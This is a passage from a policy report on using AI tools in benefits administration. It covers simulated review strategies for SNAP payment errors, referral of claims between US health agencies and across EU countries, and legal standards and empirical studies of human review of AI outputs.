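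Separate thresholds can help. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend considering them when the confidence measure is more reliable for some kinds of case than for others, but note that setting several thresholds takes more data. Small groups have the least data. An agency could also calculate a separate conformal cutoff for each group, so that the 95% applies within the group, but 40 past cases would give it a very rough cutoff. Until it has more cases, it could have a person review every case with irregular earnings and accept the delay. Setting thresholds by type of income is also legally safer than setting them by ethnicity or disability, even if the agency is worried about an ethnic disparity.

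### A simulation of three review strategies in SNAP

No state has published a trial that compares ways of choosing SNAP cases for review. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (November 2026) by Alex Chohlas-Wood of New York University. Chohlas-Wood asked how states could most cheaply get their payment error rates below the 6% at which cost sharing begins.

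The data come from federal quality control. Each month states draw a random sample of households receiving SNAP, and auditors re-examine their files, interview them again and work out the correct benefit. In the 2024 fiscal year, a payment counted as an error if it differed from the correct benefit by more than $56. The records show which part of the case was wrong and why, for example that a worker entered wages incorrectly. Chohlas-Wood used the 2022 and 2023 records to train a risk model and rank the costliest kinds of error, and tested the strategies on 2024 cases from the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia.

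The simulation grouped errors into 12 categories, such as earned income or housing costs, and compared these strategies:

| Strategy | Order of work | Assumed time and success |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Cases with the highest scores first, checking chosen categories in each | 10 minutes per category; 50% chance of correcting the errors in it |
| AI flags | Flags in the categories with the most error dollars first | 5 minutes per flag; 80% chance of correcting a real error |
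| Combined | All flags in order of risk, then category checks in cases without flags | As above for each kind of check |

The risk model was adapted from the Better Government Lab's open-source code and used features such as household size, income, housing costs and time since the last approval.

Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags instead of running an AI system. The simulation used errors that auditors had recorded, and assumed that an AI system could detect data-entry mistakes and misapplied rules from the file, but not undisclosed income. It flagged a random 80% of the detectable errors, then added enough false flags that 80% of all flags were correct.

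In 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia), the error rate started at 6% or more. Combined review brought the rate below 6% in 26 of them, risk scores alone in 25, and AI flags alone in 19. In the 25 where both combined review and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median, and combined review was cheaper in 22. These costs include the state's share of reviewers' time, at $30 an hour, but not building the software or correcting the errors reviewers found.

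California and Massachusetts show why the strategies complement each other. In California, reviewing flagged cases quickly brought the error rate below 6%, while using risk scores took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flagged cases before the rate had fallen far enough, and only ordinary checks could find the remaining errors. In the District of Columbia, combined review removed 55% of the error dollars, just short of the required 57% or so.

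Much of the sevenfold difference comes from the assumptions about reviewers. If a flag takes five minutes to review, 80% of flags are right and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors, each correction takes about eight minutes. A category check that takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time takes twenty minutes per success, even if every category checked contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of category checks to 80%, the same as for flags, the difference fell to 2.8-fold and both strategies succeeded in all 27 jurisdictions.

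The simulation may also put ordinary review at a disadvantage by assuming it takes too long. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers checked earned and unearned income together in under five minutes, while the simulation allowed twenty minutes for the same two categories. Halving the time to five minutes per category reduced the difference to 3.5 times. The simulation did not test faster reviews, but at the case study's pace the difference would presumably fall further, perhaps to about two times. The caseworkers may have been less thorough than the simulation assumes, so this estimate is rough.

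Combined review kept its advantage in every variation tested. Even when the risk scores identified exactly which cases contained an error, using them alone cost three times as much as combined review, because reviewers still had to find the error within each case. This is the study's strongest evidence for specific flags, provided that an AI system can produce flags that are usually right.

In the simulation, Chohlas-Wood varied how many real errors the system flagged but not the share of flags that were correct. If only 20% of flags were correct, each correction would take about 31 minutes of review instead of eight. Michigan has not disclosed what share of its assistant's flags are correct, so the simulation's result may not apply to that assistant.

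The simulation also leaves out much of what matters to applicants. The data cover only households that received benefits, so they contain no wrongful refusals. The simulation did not measure delays or extra requests for documents, and Chohlas-Wood says that trials in practice should measure both. The public files also omit households found to be ineligible, so the starting error rates are generally a few points below the official ones, which may make 6% look easier to reach. Errors of $56 or less do not count towards a state's error rate, so in a state with a higher income ceiling, the mother's overpayment of about $50 a month would not affect the rate, although she might still have to repay it.

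### When flags exceed staff time

The simulation adds staff time until a state reaches its target, but a real agency has a fixed number of reviewers in any given month. Suppose its software produces 150 flags a day, each flag takes five minutes to review, and two reviewers can each spend six hours a day on them. They clear 144 a day, six fewer than arrive, so after twenty working days 120 are waiting. If a quarter of the waiting applicants then phone or resend a document each day, and each contact takes a reviewer five minutes, the reviewers lose the time for another 30 flags a day and the backlog grows by 36 a day instead of six.

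Missouri's SNAP call centres had a feedback problem of this kind. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies them using records from *Holmes v. Knodell*, in which a federal court held that the state had violated applicants' right to due process. Applicants had to complete an interview, but many could not get through. In one month of 2023, half of all refusals were for a missed interview. The study concerns phone interviews rather than AI flags, so it applies to review queues only by analogy.

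The usual formula for staffing call centres, Erlang-A, assumes that people who hang up never call back, so impatient callers shorten the queue. But people who need food usually call back, so each abandoned call adds to the next day's work. Daw and colleagues built a model that includes these repeat calls and later calls from recipients who have to renew. At one centre with 52 staff and about 2,900 calls a day, they estimated that only about 620 calls came from people newly seeking benefits. Getting the average wait there below one minute would take 125 staff according to Erlang-A and 194 according to their model.

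These figures are approximate. Court records do not show how many callers tried again, and the model's estimates of the time to reach a worker at this centre were off by 27 minutes on average, against an observed wait of nearly two hours. The direction of the error in Erlang-A is more certain than its size. An agency makes a similar mistake if it plans its reviews by multiplying the number of flagged cases by the minutes each review takes, but leaves out the extra contacts that delay causes.

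Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff, but Daw and colleagues calculate that it could get the same improvement with no new staff by cutting the time per call by 75% or by extending the approval period from six months to a year. With 50 more staff, a 50% cut in call time would be enough. An agency might similarly reduce the work in a review queue by showing the reviewer the flagged entry beside the payslip it came from, or by turning off a type of flag that is nearly always wrong.

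If there are still too many flags, the agency should rank them by expected benefit per minute, (p − h)C divided by the review time. For example, suppose two flags each need five minutes and reviewers correct 80% of real errors. One flag has an 80% chance of revealing a $50 error, so reviewing it saves $32 on average. The other has only a 10% chance of revealing an $800 error, but reviewing it saves $64 on average, so it should come first. Nine out of ten flags like the second will be false. That is acceptable if the reviewer can dismiss them from the file alone, but if each one requires another letter to the family, r should also include the family's time and the risk of delay.

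A review costs $5 only if the agency can buy more staff time at that price. In SNAP, the experienced workers who are best at checking cases are often also needed for interviews. At the Missouri centre, where an average call took 22 minutes, two ten-minute reviews would take nearly as long as one call. An agency that moves staff from the phones to reviews could therefore lower its payment error rate while more eligible people lose their claims because they cannot get an interview.

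The agency also has to decide in advance what happens to flags that nobody reviews before the legal deadline. A flag on an otherwise complete approval is only a suspicion, and most files with a 2% or 10% chance of error are correct. If the deadline is close, the authorised worker should approve the claim on the evidence in the file and leave the flag for a later check. Cases stopped by a compulsory trigger cannot be decided this way, so reviewers should work on those first.

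## Sending the case to the competent institution

If an office finds that it cannot decide a claim, it could simply tell the applicant to apply elsewhere. But then she would have to start again, with a later filing date and the same papers to find twice. A proper referral has six steps:

1. Identify the benefit, separately for each member of the household.
2. Find the body with the legal power to decide it.
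3. Send that body the whole file, not only the result.
4. Keep the date on which the applicant first claimed.
5. Obtain an acknowledgement, and stay responsible for the case until it arrives.
6. Make sure that the outcome reaches the applicant and the office that sent the case.

Software can do much of this work, but the duties must come from a law or an agreement. Without one, an office is not bound by the applicant's original filing date. Two of the most developed sets of rules govern health coverage in the United States and cross-border social security in the European Union.

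### Assessment and determination in US health coverage

A health insurance exchange is a public marketplace where people buy private insurance, often with a federal tax credit. A family can use the same application to claim Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). The exchange's software can calculate whether the children qualify, but the state agency makes the decision unless the state has delegated that power.

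Where the federal government runs the exchange, the state chooses between two models, according to the federal guidance *Will the Federally-Facilitated Exchange (FFE) only do assessments of Medicaid and CHIP* (2020). In the first, the exchange assesses applicants and transfers their accounts to the state, which completes the determination. In the second, the state accepts the exchange's determinations as final. Both models apply to claims based on income.

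Suppose the mother with the missing payslip applies for her children's coverage through the exchange. Her monthly income is $2,881 or $3,010, depending on whether her extra shifts count. States must in effect cover children in families with incomes up to at least 138% of the poverty level. If 130% is $2,960, as assumed for her food benefits, then 138% is

2,960 × 138 ÷ 130 = $3,142.

The children qualify on either figure. The federal rules in eCFR's *Exchange Functions in the Individual Market* require the exchange to overlook a discrepancy between an applicant's statement and other records if it does not affect eligibility. The payslip delaying her SNAP claim should therefore not delay the children's coverage.

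Under the determination model, the exchange finds the children eligible, notifies the state agency and promptly sends it the information it needs to cover them, as eCFR sets out. The state enrols them without deciding the claim again. But if the federal exchange finds a conflict between the application and federal data, or finds no data, it transfers the case to the state to resolve and decide. The state therefore reviews these cases even if it has chosen the determination model.

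Under the assessment model, the exchange can find only that the children are potentially eligible. It must then send the state everything in the application and any information it has obtained or verified itself. A Medicaid regulation, 42 CFR 435.1200 (reproduced on FindLaw), sets out the state's duties. The state must tell the exchange it has received the account, decide the claim without asking for a new application or for documents already in the account, and report the outcome to the exchange, which must accept it. Federal rules normally allow 45 days for a Medicaid decision that does not depend on disability.

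For these children, the assessment model adds a wait and a risk that the file gets lost, while the second review adds little because their cases are clear. The second review is more useful in borderline cases. The exchange may assess income and immigration status without considering how the state agency applies the same standards, so the two can reach different answers on the same facts.

### When the assessment is negative

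Suppose the exchange's software misreads a payslip and finds the children over the income limit for Medicaid. Only the state can refuse them, so this finding is not a refusal. The exchange must notify the mother and let her either withdraw the Medicaid claim or request a full determination by the state. If she requests one, the exchange must send the state the same full file.

The weakness is that she has to ask. A parent who reads that her children do not appear to qualify may reasonably withdraw the application, because she cannot know that the software misread her payslip. The regulation helps her only if she appeals against the decision on her tax credit. If the appeals body then finds the children potentially eligible, the law treats the Medicaid application as never withdrawn. A person should therefore check a negative assessment before the letter goes out, as with any refusal.

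The exchange must also check whether the applicant might qualify for Medicaid on other grounds, such as disability. If the application indicates that she might, the exchange must send the file to the state and tell her that it has done so. While the state decides, the exchange treats her as ineligible for Medicaid so that it can still consider her for the tax credit.

One household may need decisions from two competent bodies. In a state that has not extended Medicaid to most adults on low incomes, the mother would probably earn too much for Medicaid herself, while her children qualify. She would then need the exchange's decision on a tax credit and the state's decision on the children's Medicaid. The agencies must send a combined notice as far as feasible, or else explain in each letter how the decisions relate.

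If she had applied to the state first, the exchange would have similar duties. It could not require a second application, repeat checks the state had properly made, or ask for papers the state had sent. But these rules do not cover SNAP. An application to the exchange does not start the thirty-day limit for food benefits, even if it contains every fact a SNAP worker would need.

Transfers have gone wrong on a large scale. When the federal exchange opened in October 2013, it could not yet send complete electronic accounts to the states, so it sent summary files at first. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office found that the federal arrangements put people at risk of coverage gaps when they moved between Medicaid and exchange plans, and that some people had both at once. This evidence is old and does not show what share of accounts go missing today. A state could measure that share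 by checking the exchange's list of sent accounts against the state's own acknowledgements and decisions.

### Claims lodged in the wrong EU country

EU law leaves each country to design its own benefits and coordinates them for people who live or work in more than one country. Regulation 883/2004 contains the main rules, and Regulation 987/2009 sets out the procedure.

Article 81 of Regulation 883/2004 protects someone who lodges a claim, declaration or appeal in the wrong country. If a corresponding body there receives it within the time limit, it is valid, and that body must forward it without delay. The competent country must treat the date that body received it as the filing date. Suppose a widow in Portugal has until 31 March to claim a French pension and hands her claim to the Portuguese pension office on 28 March. She is in time even if the claim reaches France in May.

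Regulation 987/2009 adds that an institution is not liable for another institution's delay in forwarding a claim, and that its failure to act on the delayed claim does not count as a decision. The widow therefore keeps her filing date but could wait months without a refusal she can appeal.

These rules cover social security but not social assistance, so a European equivalent of SNAP would probably fall outside them. The two can be hard to distinguish. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text of a recent revision, social security benefits are based on a legally defined position, not on a discretionary assessment of a person's needs. A program that routes claims across borders must classify the benefit before it looks for the right country.

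### Two countries and one family benefit

Family benefits are more complicated because two countries may owe them. A country where a parent works generally has priority over one where the family only lives. If the parents work in different countries, the country where the children live has priority, provided one parent works there. The other country pays a supplement if its benefit is higher.

Suppose the children live with their mother in Slovakia and their father works in Austria, and that the family benefit is €120 a month in Slovakia and €300 in Austria. If the mother has no job, Austria has priority and pays the full €300. If she works in Slovakia, Slovakia pays €120 and Austria adds €180. The family should receive €300 either way, but if a program wrongly recorded her as having no job, the amount requested from Austria would be €120 a month too high.

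If the mother has no job and applies in Slovakia, Article 60 of Regulation 987/2009 requires the Slovak institution to decide provisionally that Austria has priority, forward the application without delay and tell her. The Austrian institution then has two months to take a position. If it does not respond, the provisional decision applies and Austria must pay. Her filing date in Slovakia also counts in Austria.

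This rule helps the family, because an institution cannot avoid paying by ignoring the file. But it also lets a preliminary view become binding without anyone in the receiving country examining it. If software drafts the provisional decision, an official in the sending institution should therefore check the facts that decide priority, above all where each parent works. If Austria objects in time, a separate procedure determines who pays provisionally, and a commission of government representatives can try to settle the dispute.

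Institutions send these files through the Electronic Exchange of Social Security Information (EESSI). According to *Reforming EU social security coordination* (Pape, 2026), it connects about 3,400 institutions in 32 countries: the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. An employee selects the type of case and the receiving institution and fills in a standard electronic document, which travels through each country's access point in a decentralised system. Standard fields reduce translation problems, and the system keeps the messages about a case together. But EESSI only carries the file, so if the employee selects the wrong institution, the file still goes there.

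### What the 2026 revision changes

The European Commission proposed reforming both regulations in 2016, and national governments rejected a provisional deal in 2021. The European Parliament approved a new agreement on 7 July 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Social security coordination* (2026) announced its final adoption on 28 September. The revision, Regulation (EU) 2026/2359, entered into force on 1 November 2026, but most of the changes apply only from 1 November 2028, according to *EU:n sosiaaliturvasäännöt muuttuvat* (2026), a notice from Kela, the Finnish benefits agency. *La Unión Europea introduce nuevas reglas de Seguridad Social para el desplazamiento* (2026), from the law firm Garrigues, gives 2 November 2028 for the new rules on workers posted abroad. The changes will apply to Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom only after separate approval procedures.

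The most important change for referral is which country pays unemployment benefit. At present, the country of residence generally pays it to people who live in one country and work in another. Pape explains that under the new rules, the country of work pays for six months if the person has completed 22 weeks in its system, and the country of residence then takes over. The 22 weeks must be uninterrupted. Luxembourg, where a large share of the workforce lives abroad, has at least three more years to prepare.

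A different test applies to people who move to another country for work. The country of their latest job is competent if they completed an uninterrupted month of insurance or work there. If they didn't, the country where they worked before is competent, provided that they completed such a month there. If they completed one in neither country, the country of the latest job is competent. Someone who worked in Spain for two years and then in Belgium for three weeks would claim from Spain, and registering with the Belgian employment service would count as registering in Spain. A rules engine can easily apply this test, but only if the form asks for the exact dates of each job.

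The revision also divides family benefits into those that mainly replace a parent's earnings while they raise a child and those that go towards general family expenses. A country treats the two kinds separately when it calculates a supplement, and it may reserve the first kind for the parent concerned. Software that labels both "family benefit" could compare the wrong amounts.

If an institution pays a benefit and later turns out not to be competent, the institutions will be able to settle the money between themselves. The Council of the EU's text extends the existing procedure for provisional payments to these cases. The settlement can cover up to three years before the institutions began talks, regardless of any limit in national law. An institution that can recover its money has less reason to delay a claim while it disputes competence.

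The text also mentions an automatic acknowledgement of receipt when workers or employers ask online which country's social security law covers them. This does not extend to every benefit claim that one institution forwards to another. Kela says that the countries will have to modify their electronic exchange system before the new rules apply. In *The revision of EU social security coordination rules*, the European Social Insurance Platform (ESIP), an association of social insurance institutions, also expects many operational changes. An agency that routes claims automatically will have to update its rules in 2028.

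### What the handover record contains

The file that travels with the case needs to let the next official decide it without starting again. The US rules require the exchange to send everything that it received, obtained or verified. They date from before agencies used language models, and it is unclear whether "information obtained" includes a model's output or its version number. It is safer for the agreement between the two bodies to list the fields. For the children's coverage, the record might look like this:

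| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Benefit and competent authority | Medicaid for two children; state Medicaid agency |
| Claim number and filing date | One number for the whole life of the claim; 3 March, at the exchange |
| Verified facts and their sources | Ages and citizenship from federal records; gross pay of $1,340 from the payslip of 27 February, with an employee's check of the model's reading |
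| Missing facts | Second payslip; whether the extra shifts will continue |
| Rule version | State income limit for children in force on 3 March |
| AI output and model version | "Potentially eligible"; name and version of each model, date of the run |
| Reason for referral | The exchange may assess but not determine |
| Deadline | 17 April, 45 days after filing |
| Messages to the applicant | Letter of 4 March about the transfer |

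The second payslip cannot change the children's result, but listing it helps keep the next official from taking $1,340 as the mother's usual pay. If the exchange receives no acknowledgement and sends the account again, the single claim number lets the state see that it is the same claim and avoid opening a second one.

The source of each fact affects how far the state may rely on it. Under the Medicaid regulation, the state must accept the exchange's finding on an individual condition, such as citizenship, without checking it again if the exchange used the state's own procedures or ones the state has approved. This saves families from proving the same thing twice, but it could also let a misread payslip through unchecked. If a language model read the payslip, the record should show this, and the state should approve that method only after testing it.

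### Whether to show the reviewer the AI's conclusion

The record should always contain the AI output, because the agency may need it for an appeal or an audit. Whether the reviewer should see it first is a separate question. A reviewer who opens a file marked "not eligible" may look for reasons to agree. But if the output is hidden, the reviewer may spend ten minutes searching for a mistake that the model has already located.

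When the reviewer should see the model's output probably depends on what it contains. If it points to a particular entry, such as a monthly income of $2,800 that should be $3,010, the reviewer can check it against the payslips and should see it immediately. If it gives an overall conclusion in a case that calls for judgement, the reviewer should read the facts and record a view before seeing it. The agency can then count how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the output.

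The reason given for referral can reveal the model's recommendation even when the software hides it. A reviewer who reads "adverse result" knows what the model recommended, whereas "income needs an assessment" identifies the problem without suggesting an answer. In US health coverage, the transfer itself is a strong hint of the exchange's assessment. The exchange sends the state the applicants it has assessed as potentially eligible, while many of the others arrive because they asked for a full determination. Hiding the assessment would achieve little unless the state put both groups in the same queue without labels.

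### When a transfer fails

A case can reach the wrong institution because the sender lacked a fact, such as a job in another country, or used an outdated list of competent bodies. The receiving office should forward the case with the original date rather than close it. If the second office also believes it is not competent, its staff should contact the sender before forwarding the case again. Each correction should also go back to whoever maintains the routing rules.

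The problem is worse when both institutions refuse the applicant. The state could refuse a seasonal worker Medicaid because he earns too much this month, while the exchange refuses him the tax credit because his yearly income is below the poverty level, the minimum the credit generally requires. Under the rules in eCFR, if an applicant has been found over Medicaid's income limit and the exchange then verifies a yearly income below the poverty level, the exchange must give him the income information behind the Medicaid decision and follow a further verification procedure. The exchange also cannot refuse him the tax credit on the ground that he qualifies for Medicaid when the state has decided that he does not. In the EU, the two-month limit and provisional payment serve a similar purpose for family benefits. An agency whose referrals have no such rule needs an agreement on who decides when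 both bodies refuse.

Deadlines can pass during the transfer. Suppose the exchange takes five days to send the children's account, the state loads new accounts once a week, and a worker opens the account two weeks after it is loaded. Up to 26 of the 45 days will have passed before anyone at the state looks at it. If the state's software starts counting when the account arrives or when the worker opens it, the state's statistics won't include the full delay. The Medicaid regulation requires the agencies' agreement to ensure prompt decisions based on the date of the first application to any of the programmes, so the software should count from that date. The sender should also receive an alert if no acknowledgement arrives within a day or two.

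Finally, the receiving body may treat the assessment as final. The state's worker sees "potentially eligible", or its opposite, and confirms it without looking at the file. The exchange had no power to decide and the state has not examined the case, so neither has exercised the judgement the assessment model was meant to secure. The agency can make this less likely by requiring the worker to record which facts support the determination, and by labelling the exchange's result as an assessment wherever it appears on screen. If the state is willing to accept the exchange's results without examining them, it would do better to adopt the determination model openly, which at least spares the family the second wait.

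## What the human reviewer does

A state worker who confirms an exchange's finding without opening the file has not really reviewed the claim. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom now describe what a reviewer must be able to do. Researchers have tested whether people can do it, and found that reviewers often follow wrong advice and reject good advice, but catch errors under some conditions.

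### What the law requires of review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses benefit claims, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. The article also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different conclusion. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

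Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but it has no such rule for benefits decisions. An agency could therefore argue that one trained official who monitors the system is enough. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have for a case.

In the UK, human involvement determines which rules apply to a decision. The law-enforcement counterpart of Article 22A, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), refers to "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording suggests the reviewer must act before the decision takes effect, because someone who checks a refusal after the letter has been sent took no part in making it.

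The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, is revising its guidance on automated decision-making. The draft requires a person's involvement to be active rather than tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads it as requiring someone with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. The ICO's draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is dated 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, but none appears to have come out by December 2026.

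An organisation has an incentive to believe that its reviewers meet this standard. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* tells employers that they can either involve a person meaningfully and consistently, which takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, or decide without one and apply the safeguards. If an agency wrongly thinks its review is meaningful, the applicant gets neither a meaningful review nor the safeguards.

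Such mistakes seem to be common in recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Yet the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked the outputs and 2% reported no oversight. Both findings can be true, because an organisation may honestly report a check that achieves very little.

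US rules are more scattered. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, cites Colorado, which requires meaningful human review when agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects. Constitutional due process generally entitles benefit applicants to reasons and a hearing before a human officer, but it sets no standard for the caseworker who first looks at an AI output.

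### Five conditions that an agency can test

The European and British rules can be turned into five conditions, each of which an agency can check from its own records or with a short exercise.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Count how often supervisors reverse overrides, and check whether overriding harms a reviewer's performance rating | Reviewers need permission to disagree with the software but not to agree |
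| Information | Ask reviewers to find the source of each figure and the rule applied, using only what is on their screen | The screen shows a result without the payslip behind it |
| Time | Compare the minutes spent on each file with the minutes an experienced worker needs | Reviewers confirm long files within seconds |
| Competence | Give reviewers closed cases with known answers, some with a wrong AI output | Reviewers' decisions are no more accurate than the AI outputs |
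| Review before the decision takes effect | Compare the time of the review with the time of the letter or the change in payment | The letter goes out first |

All five conditions have to hold at once. Suppose the system has wrongly recorded the mother's monthly income as $2,800 and recommends approval. To catch the error, the reviewer must open both payslips, know that the conversion to monthly income uses a factor of 2.15, have a few minutes to do the sum, and be free to reject the recommendation before the agency pays. A reviewer with full authority but no access to the payslips can only guess whether the income figure is right.

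Reviewers may need more than formal authority. The ICO said in an early statement of its position that they should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system (summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). Making sure that reviewers are competent is harder. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend training but acknowledge that it is not yet clear what the training should contain, so an agency has to measure whether its own training works.

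### Early studies of public officials

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants decided on teachers' contracts using a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that should have made them doubt the prediction.

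In the first experiment, 605 participants showed no sign of deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, 904 participants showed no sign of this either, but they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither tendency. The third experiment took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, awareness of bias may help somewhat, as is assumed in Article 14. But the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

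These results are weaker evidence against automation bias than they seem. They compare deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, and participants could have deferred too much to both.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether the county should investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the software to use wrong inputs and show a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

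The call screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account, which probably helped them notice when the score did not fit. The wrong scores came from an accidental fault and were not randomly assigned, so those cases may have been unusual in other respects. Even so, this is good evidence that experienced staff can sometimes recognise a machine's errors in their ordinary work.

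### The trial with benefits caseworkers

The experiment closest to the work of a benefits office is a randomised trial that Gosciak and colleagues ran from May to July 2025. In it, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities, with about four years' experience on average, each answered 45 of the researchers' questions on California's SNAP rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a suggested answer, presented as a chatbot's.

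Gosciak and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong suggestion for the questions in advance and had experts verify them, so they could set the accuracy of each participant's "chatbot" at one of ten levels.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Suggestions helped on average, even in the group with the least accurate ones. But once the suggestions were more than about 80% accurate, caseworkers did worse than if they had followed them all. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call the gap between the caseworkers' accuracy and that of the suggestions the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it comes from a lack of trust.

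Thirty-five questions appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. The control group answered 38% of these correctly. A right suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 18. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where the control group scored 75% and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of this drop is uncertain. But most caseworkers would have avoided these mistakes on their own, and a reviewer ought to catch them.

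The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of how accurate the suggestions were had almost no correlation (0.04) with the actual accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Experience made little difference. The same group could trust the chatbot both too much and too little because people who accept most suggestions, whatever their quality, will accept many of a poor chatbot's errors and still reject some of an excellent chatbot's correct answers.

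An authorised benefits worker has more training in SNAP than the trial's participants and might do better. The participants also had no manual or payslip to check suggestions against, whereas a proper review provides both. But a real reviewer may be more tired or distracted. In the trial, 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because they thought including them better reflected the competing demands of casework.

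The suggestions did not save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average accuracy improvement of 40%. This is probably the trial's 21-percentage-point gain divided by the control group's 49% accuracy, which is about 43%. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot, during which use tended to decline.

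### A trial with unemployment adjudicators

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool for an earlier step, gathering the facts. When a worker in Colorado claims unemployment benefit after leaving a job, the official deciding the claim often has to send questions to the worker and the former employer. They built the tool from small open language models to suggest topics and draft questions, which the official could edit.

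Eight officials worked on historical claims, usually ten a week, and used the tool in alternate weeks. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them. They found no clear difference in quality between questionnaires written with and without the tool, and the average saving of four seconds could easily have been chance. Yet all eight officials called the tool useful, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that it worked.

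Two of the officials said that the tool often showed them topics they would have missed, and their questionnaires were clearly better with it. Without the tool, reviewers strongly preferred the other officials' work to theirs, but that preference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to show that the tool mainly helps weaker staff, but if it does, the outcome of a claim would depend less on who handles it.

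When reviewers compared questionnaires written without AI during the trial with those Colorado had originally sent, they preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals only 26% of the time. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, taken more care because they were in a trial, or benefited from working without a backlog. If the lack of a backlog was the main reason, giving staff more time would improve quality more than this AI tool did.

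### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that most assume, without testing it, that people can catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that they generally cannot. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can promise that a person will check the results and so adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. If the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

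One objection to the UK's choice between meaningful human involvement and safeguards is that a nominal reviewer can deprive an applicant of her data-protection right to demand a real one. She keeps her ordinary right of appeal, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm too, or cannot reach a different result because the AI system has replaced the other criteria.

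Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for this kind of decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The CDT report accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a milder conclusion. It agrees that staff struggle to judge algorithmic advice, even with training, and that the most effective way to limit harm is to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate. It still recommends involving a person in individual decisions, with enough time, information and support to overrule the system, and giving benefit recipients a say from the design stage onwards. Some of its support is weak, since it cites Green's article for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, although the article's main argument weighs against that claim.

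Allegheny County is a better counterexample to Green's argument. The call screeners there did what he doubts people can do, without special training in spotting faulty scores, so his argument does not hold for all human review. But the Los Angeles trial shows that agencies cannot take this ability for granted, and his demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable in both cases. A test would have given Allegheny County reason to trust its staff, and would warn an agency whose reviewers resemble the Los Angeles caseworkers.

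In SNAP, the law reserves certification for merit staff, so an agency cannot remove the reviewer. If tests show that the staff cannot oversee a tool, the agency has to improve the review or stop using the tool.

### Evidence for different designs of review

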